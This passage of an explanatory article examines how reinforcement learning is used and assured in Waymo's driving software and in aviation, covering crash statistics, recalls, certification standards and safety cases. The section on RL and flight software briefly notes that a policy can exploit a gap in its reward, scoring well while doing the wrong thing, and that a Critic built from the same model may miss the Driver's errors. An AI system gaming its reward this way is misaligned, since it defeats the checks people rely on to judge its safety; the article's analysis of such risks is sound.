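Waymo uses RL to train the Driver in what it calls the inner loop. The Driver acts in simulated traffic, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts. The simulated traffic has to react to the Driver, because if the Driver brakes in a replay of a recorded drive, the car behind continues as recorded and may pass straight through it. Waymo therefore called reactive simulation essential for RL in its August 2026 post on the lessons of 200 million miles.

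The outer loop starts with records of the fleet's real driving, in which the Critic identifies poor behaviour. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the new version in the Simulator and releases it once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Training on corrected examples seems closer to supervised learning than to RL. By this account, Waymo doesn't use trial and error in traffic to learn which actions earn a reward, so it doesn't need the theorems on safe exploration.

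Neither post gives the reward function, the share of training that uses RL, or how much RL changes the finished Driver. Without these, nobody outside the company could state or check a guarantee for the policy.

### How independent is the safety layer?

The December post also describes a separate layer in the car that verifies each trajectory the Driver proposes. This layer resembles a safety filter, whose proof holds whatever the policy does. In August, Waymo called the layer "independent" and a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. But Waymo also called it "AI-based" and said it uses techniques like RL to check plans against physical constraints and traffic laws.

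That description could fit two very different designs. In one, fixed equations for braking and clearance determine whether a plan is acceptable, and learned networks only supply the positions and speeds. In the other, a network trained partly with RL determines this. The second design would need its own evidence of safety, because a learned checker can miss hazards just as a learned driver can.

Separate pieces of software can also fail for the same reason. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 trips and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 10 million trips. But if 10% of the dangerous proposals arise because the decoder missed a pedestrian, and the layer misses the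 same pedestrian, a dangerous trajectory gets through about once in 100,000 trips, a hundred times as often.

Training has the same weakness. If the Foundation Model represents cyclists' movements incorrectly, the Simulator may produce unrealistic cyclists, the Driver may learn to rely on their behavior, and the Critic may rate the resulting driving as good. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but the Critic comes from the same model as the Driver and so may miss the Driver's errors.

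The design also has protections. Lidar and radar can detect objects that a camera misses, and the network produces an explicit list of objects that a checker can test. Real driving also exposes errors that the Driver and Simulator share. The most useful evidence would be how often the layer intervenes and how often it misses a danger that the Driver also missed, but Waymo has published neither figure in its two accounts.

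Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network can learn by imitating people, by RL or by both, so a company that uses one may rely on RL heavily or not at all. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems didn't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. He has tried both approaches, but he also has a commercial interest in favouring Waymo's. Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants favour a company with years of testing and driving data.

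### The crash record

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A table on the page compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
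|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that the published figures imply, about 3, 80 and 183, and assume that the human rates are exact. Waymo had about three serious crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. One or two more Waymo crashes would noticeably change the percentage, but the gap is far too large to be luck.

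The counts include every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or stopped Waymo car in service, whoever was at fault, but exclude cars in legal parking spaces. The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Front-to-rear crashes, where even a car that drives perfectly can do little to avoid being hit from behind, fell by 48% and now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

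The intervals account only for chance, but the human crash rates also depend on judgement. These rates come from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between parts of a city. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

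The company wrote this analysis about itself. It has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

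Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage throughout that period, so the researchers had to decide which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% met that standard. Comparing all 736 with human police reports would overstate the automated vehicles' crash rate more than fourfold.

Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. According to IIHS, other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. DSHR (2026), a blog, quotes an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. That estimate is much weaker evidence than the IIHS result until someone has sorted the crash reports in the same way, but it does show why Waymo's record can't be taken to represent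 the whole industry.

The fleet data also can't show how much RL contributes to the low crash rate or to the crashes that remain, because the rate reflects a whole system that includes lidar, maps, networks trained on human driving, the onboard safety layer, remote staff and the company's choice of streets. If engineers removed RL from training, the rate might rise a lot or barely change. Waymo could test this, but public roads would be a poor place to do it, because a company would need about 2.2 billion miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in injury crashes.

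### What mileage can prove about deaths

Deaths are what people most want to know about, and the hardest outcome to measure. Suppose a fleet's true rate is $r$ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$e^{-rn}=0.05,\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

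Under the statistical *rule of three*, a company needs $3/(1.2\times10^{-8})=250$ million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet is no worse than a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, brought this argument into the debate about autonomous cars. The distance seemed impractical at the time, since a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover it. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites the study's conclusion that the public will need measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

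Accumulating miles is less of an obstacle than it was. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, and its cars drove about 50 million more in the next three months. At that pace, they would drive 250 million miles in about 15 months.

The US road fatality rate, the human benchmark for robotaxis, has meanwhile fallen slightly. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, though winter quarters are usually lower. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half of the year. At a rate of 1.10, the rule of three requires 273 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo had driven by June.

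But the rule applies only to a record without deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, among them an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the rider and drove off. Every death in the record raises the distance needed:

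| Deaths | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to match 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million |

With these two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate after 271.3 million miles is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. The miles driven so far are therefore too few to rule out that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, though this bound is not evidence that they are.

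The comparison is also too harsh on Waymo in one respect. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, by Waymo's figures. Excluding deaths caused by other drivers would leave Waymo with no deaths from these two cases and an upper bound of 1.11, but the human rate would need the same adjustment, because it includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, where Waymo drove few or none of these miles.

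A third death came after the June cut-off, in Dallas in August 2026, when an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had detected him 150 feet away and slowed from 24 to about 5 miles an hour before he hit its side. This would count as a fatal crash in an average, although the car seems to have driven well.

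Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths, and points to a reconstruction of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo Driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results give some reason to expect fewer deaths, but they come from the manufacturer's own simulation.

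Fleets can be compared with human drivers much sooner on less severe outcomes. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet at least matches that rate.

### What critics say about the averages

Every calculation so far treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo keeps replacing the software. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles before the next one replaces it. Even if nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. If there are no serious crashes either, the upper bound on their rate is 0.3 per million miles, still above the human rate. A version that made the cars much more dangerous could therefore be replaced before there was enough data to detect the change.

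Waymo replies that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool versions, and that recent miles make up most of its total. For new releases, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It then uses crash data to check that process after release. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for the safety of today's software must come from the company's internal tests rather than public mileage.

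Remote staff can give a car additional information when it encounters something confusing, so the crash rate is for cars with human help available. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. But the crash rate provides little evidence of how the same software would perform with fewer staff per car or with the radio link down.

There is less safety evidence for new cities. Waymo served 15 US cities in November 2026, but the comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets much snow. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo 4% worse than human drivers using a small sample, while Waymo's later figures, based on 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes. A small sample can therefore settle little, and a company that expands quickly will always have some cities with small samples.

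The choice of human baseline has caused the most argument. The average human driver baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but robotaxis mostly replace professional drivers. A July 2026 report from Hunter College in New York made this case. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* summarises the report's claims that the city's for-hire vehicles are 14 times safer than its average driver, and that Waymo has a worse record than those vehicles on severe crashes. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers have since retracted that safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. A comparison with professional drivers is still worthwhile, but it can't rely on these figures.

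Waymo answers that nobody publishes the crashes and mileage of taxi drivers in enough detail for a comparison. It instead cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. To match Waymo, professional drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average, which some groups may manage but would be difficult.

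Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of autonomous vehicles, objects to the whole method. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he called Waymo's claims overstated and said it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. Until then, he expects people to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, because he thinks society will not accept a car that endangers schoolchildren even if it is safer on average.

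Waymo takes the opposite view and argues for expanding now, citing RAND modelling in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The two sides could agree on every number above and still disagree, because Waymo is counting injuries while the other side is asking whether the car did something no competent driver would do.

The injury data are strong enough that "overstated" seems too dismissive for the cities where Waymo has driven most. Koopman is right to be cautious about deaths, new software and other companies. The incidents deserve separate attention because most of them never enter the crash data.

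### Failures that the averages hide

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had fully deployed the fix by 17 November that year. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents don't count towards the crash rate, although each of them might have put a child in front of a moving car.

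Children are also at risk when everyone follows the usual rules. In January 2026 an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to a preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The board investigates such crashes to find their causes, which injury counts don't show.

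Road works have been an even more persistent problem. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In the autumn, three more cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

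Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. This was its second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes it reports is not evidence of safety on freeways.

Days after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which the cars had entered 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The filing contained no final remedy, so the cars stayed off freeways.

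The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene where the vision-language model helps the Driver. Waymo says that model is too slow for real-time control and supplies only hints.

The safety layer is supposed to check plans against traffic laws, but it evidently didn't stop these cars. The sensors or networks may have failed to recognise the signal or the stop arm, leaving the layer nothing to enforce. The layer may have recognised it but lacked the rule. Or the Critic may have penalised the behaviour too lightly in training, much as the Tartu simulator failed to penalise drivers who went round the end of a short stop line. Only the last would be a failure of RL, and a list of incidents doesn't show which one occurred.

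## What approval rules ask for

California barred Waymo from its freeways only after the cars had made repeated mistakes there. In aviation, a manufacturer must persuade the authority that a system is safe before it carries passengers, when there is no service record to consult. Authorities have long-standing rules for doing this with ordinary software, but those rules are poorly suited to a network trained with RL.

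### How ordinary flight software wins approval

The manufacturer first lists what could go wrong and how bad each failure would be. For large passenger aircraft, the severity determines the highest acceptable failure rate and the *development assurance level* (DAL), which sets how much checking the software needs.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest rate per flight hour | DAL | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
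|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | $10^{-7}$ | B | 30 million |
| Major: much heavier workload for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | C | 300,000 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | $10^{-3}$ | D | 3,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three, at 95% confidence.

The figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them.

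A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to test software for 3 billion hours, so nobody does. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, instead sets rules for how engineers develop it. Every requirement must be traceable to specific code and tests, and all code must serve a requirement. At DAL A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These rules don't produce a failure rate, but nobody can measure one that low, so authorities accept disciplined development instead.

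Suppose a requirement forbids an aircraft from speeding up within 500 feet of another. In ordinary code, an engineer can point to the line that compares the distance with 500, and test it at 499 and 501. A trained network has no such line. Its behaviour at 499 feet depends on thousands of weights, which also affect its behaviour for other inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that coverage tests become meaningless because a network does the same calculations for every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

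RL makes the problem worse because the designer writes only a reward, whereas supervised learning has labelled examples that testers can use as a rough specification. If the reward has a gap, like the short stop line in the Tartu simulator, a policy can score well and still do the wrong thing.

### One in a billion and $1-\delta$

In a theorem that holds with probability $1-\delta$, $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky training run, so $1-\delta$ is not a reliability figure that can be compared with the authority's $10^{-9}$, which applies to every hour the aircraft flies after training.

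Suppose a theorem guarantees, with $\delta=0.05$, that a policy fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Suppose also that a policy from an unlucky training run fails once in 100,000 hours. The average rate over many training runs could then be as high as

$$0.95\times10^{-9}+0.05\times10^{-5}\approx5\times10^{-7}$$

which is 500 times the limit. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 brings the second term down to $10^{-9}$. In many theorems the data needed grow only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so this takes about three times as much data.

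Even a good average failure rate across training runs would offer little reassurance, because every aircraft in the fleet runs the same network. If an unlucky training run produced a network that failed catastrophically once per 100,000 flight hours, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have 30 such failures a year.

Tightening the accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes far more experience than tightening $\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten decisions a second, the theorem for finite MDPs has a horizon of about ten seconds. An hour contains 360 such periods, so a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour is $2.8\times10^{-12}$ per period. If a crash loses 100 in reward, $\varepsilon$ must be $2.8\times10^{-10}$, which takes about $10^{19}$ times as much experience as $\varepsilon=1$.

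At Gigaflow's speed, one machine could simulate the 3 billion test hours in about a year. But this would measure the failure rate in the simulator, and its programmers may well have left out events that happen once in a billion hours.

The proof behind a safety filter includes no failure probability $\delta$, so the real failure rate depends on how often the filter's model is wrong. If the filter allows for a position error of 1 metre and the true error exceeds that once in 10,000 hours, the proof alone can't support a claimed failure rate below $10^{-4}$ per hour.

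### What the aviation documents cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement. EASA publishes concept papers as guidance and is separately writing binding rules. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

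| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning methods | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Mainly supervised, done before service | Levels 1 and 2, initially not DAL A or B |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August | Adds RL and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 |
| EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Not yet final | Supervised and unsupervised | Levels 1 and 2, no learning in service |
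| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft | Supervised, frozen before service | DAL C at most |

RL entered EASA's guidance only in June 2026, when the agency released Proposed Issue 03. The announcement lists RL among the additions, but not learning in service (EASA, 2026). EASA's proposed rules of November 2025, written in response to the EU's AI Act, leave RL for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. They also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to comments on these rules or publish a second proposal adapting them to particular parts of aviation.

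The joint standard is running late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August 2025, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a separate report on what it lacks for RL. The committee has left RL to the standard's second issue.

No European aviation rule in force and no finished industry standard sets out how a manufacturer can get an RL controller approved, but a manufacturer can still negotiate special conditions for a single project. The US FAA prefers to start with single projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is only DAL D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The FAA also separates "learned" AI,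 which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will begin with learned AI.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case from Assurance Platform, describes an RL system in a similarly modest role. The agent suggests changes of heading and altitude, and a human controller decides. EASA's proposed rules, as they stand, don't cover RL in any role, so even this system would fall outside them.

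The ceiling at DAL C fits the required failure rates. A team can gather the 300,000 representative test hours needed to demonstrate the rate for a major failure, especially with many aircraft or a well-checked simulator. Direct testing can't demonstrate the rates for DAL A and B, and the code-tracing rules that normally provide the missing assurance don't work for a neural network.

EASA wants *learning assurance* to make up for the missing link between requirements and code. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists what EASA asks for in its concept paper, including numerical bounds on how well the network generalises, checks against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour throughout the *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is meant to handle. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of Proposed Issue 03, describes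 this domain as a "proxy" for the missing link. Engineers can show that an output occurred under conditions they had declared and tested, even though they can't explain it by pointing to a rule.

Theorems supply some of this. Standard learning theory gives generalisation bounds if the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in service. That condition may not hold in RL because the policy's own actions affect which situations come next, so test cases gathered under an older policy may not represent the situations a new one encounters.

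Verifiers can prove statements about every input in a range, as they did for the ACAS Xu networks, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance in which none was both complete and able to handle large problems. EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no untested gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Ten quantities with ten intervals each would produce 10 billion boxes. The same exponential growth made the two-car junction so hard to learn.

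### Rules for road vehicles

Road rules mostly concern how the vehicle behaves and how the company manages risk, rather than how the company trains its software. So they neither single out RL nor exclude it.

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, at up to 130 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. The car must avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver would avoid, and the authority tests the car and audits the manufacturer's safety process. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which was on the agenda for adoption in June 2026, adds a safety case and continued reporting from the road. Approval applies to a specific software version, and the manufacturer must assess whether an update affects it.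 A car that kept learning in traffic would keep changing its approved software, so a frozen policy is much easier to get approved.

ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard about hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then redesign the system to deal with the known hazards and search for unknown ones. The standard suits learned policies, which can crash even when every part works. A proof about a safety filter can help show that a known situation is no longer hazardous. It won't reveal unknown hazards, though an RL adversary like the one that beat KataGo might.

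UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, requires a safety case for vehicles without a human driver and an independent assessment of that case. The standard lists many hazards that the case must address, including those of machine learning, but sets no maximum failure rate. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general rather than particular methods.

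In the United States, federal law doesn't require anyone to approve driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA acts afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating and pursuing recalls. Waymo's school bus recall, for example, came after its cars had passed stopped buses. States can be stricter, and California requires permits.

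These road-vehicle rules have no counterpart to aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour for each type of catastrophic failure. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the US road death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles is about $3.3\times10^{-7}$ per hour, or 330 times that limit. "As safe as a careful human driver" is therefore a far easier target than the aviation limit, and fleet data can eventually test whether a system meets it.

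### A safety case for a learned wingman

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Its author first needs to know what could go wrong. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analyzed what could go wrong in a proposed flight test before the system was designed. A network trained with PPO would steer one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with a crewed leader. A filter based on control barrier functions would keep the two aircraft apart and inside the test range. A separate monitor would switch off the experimental software if quantities such as speed left a set range, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. Hobbs and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because testing an autonomous controller by traditional means might take hundreds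 of billions of hours.

The team listed five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to another aircraft. They then drew a diagram of who controls what. For each command, analysts using this method ask whether it would be dangerous to give it in the wrong situation, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or hold it for too long or too short a time. For example, if the filter orders the correct turn two seconds late, the aircraft may collide even though every component is working.

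A simplified argument about collisions, based on their analysis, could look like this:

- The wingman won't collide with the leader while the network is flying.
  - **1.** The filter keeps the aircraft apart as long as its model is correct. *Evidence: a theorem.*
  - **2.** The model is correct.
    - **2a.** The wingman responds to commands as the model predicts. *Evidence: flight test data.*
    - **2b.** The filter receives accurate positions for both aircraft in time. *Evidence: sensor test data.*
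    - **2c.** The leader doesn't manoeuvre too sharply. *Evidence: an operating limit, since the leader flies a planned route.*
  - **3.** The onboard computer carries out the filter's calculations correctly. *Evidence: ordinary software checks, perhaps with a proof about the code.*
  - **4.** If the model stops being correct, the safety pilot takes over in time. *Evidence: test data, plus operating limits such as daylight, clear weather and no other traffic nearby.*

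A theorem fully supports only claim 1. That is still valuable because the argument seems to work without evidence about the network, the part engineers understand least.

Claim 4, however, still depends on the network. Hobbs and colleagues list GPS failure among the events that could bring the aircraft too close together. Without accurate positions, the filter's proof no longer applies, and keeping the aircraft apart depends on the pilot seeing the leader. Within 500 feet, the wingman should therefore stay at or below the leader's altitude. Hobbs and colleagues make this a *soft constraint*, which training encourages but the filter doesn't enforce. The case therefore needs another claim, that the network keeps the leader in view, which only test data can support.

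Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose position data fail once in 10,000 hours, the aircraft are dangerously close in 1% of these failures, and the pilot then fails to recover once in 1,000 times. The collision rate is

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-2}\times10^{-3}=10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

Engineers can measure each of these three numbers in a reasonable time, which is how aviation can support a rate that nobody could test directly. If the network hides the leader from the pilot 10% of the time, and the pilot fails in one in ten of those cases, the pilot's overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The collision rate then rises to eleven times the limit, even though the theorem about the filter still holds.

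For claims about the policy itself, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing safety assurance method for machine learning to RL. Developers build the safety argument iteratively as they develop the system. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting anything.

### Arguing for a decision already made

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who devised the hazard analysis method that Hobbs and colleagues used, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

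The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the team that wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod must be safe because of its long service record. The team left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

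Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that people can fill in a checklist just as thoughtlessly. With a written argument, an outsider can at least see which assumptions to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main risks. Some newer methods require authors to record each serious doubt and how they resolved it.

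The reply is persuasive where an independent reviewer can read the whole case and refuse approval. Analysing hazards early, as Hobbs and colleagues did, also helps, because the findings can still change the design. A theorem doesn't protect against this bias and may add to it, since a proof of claim 1 looks so solid that reviewers may spend too little time on claim 2b. For American robotaxis, the conditions for a good review are only partly in place. Waymo uses a safety case to decide when its own software is ready, and federal law doesn't require anyone else to agree first.
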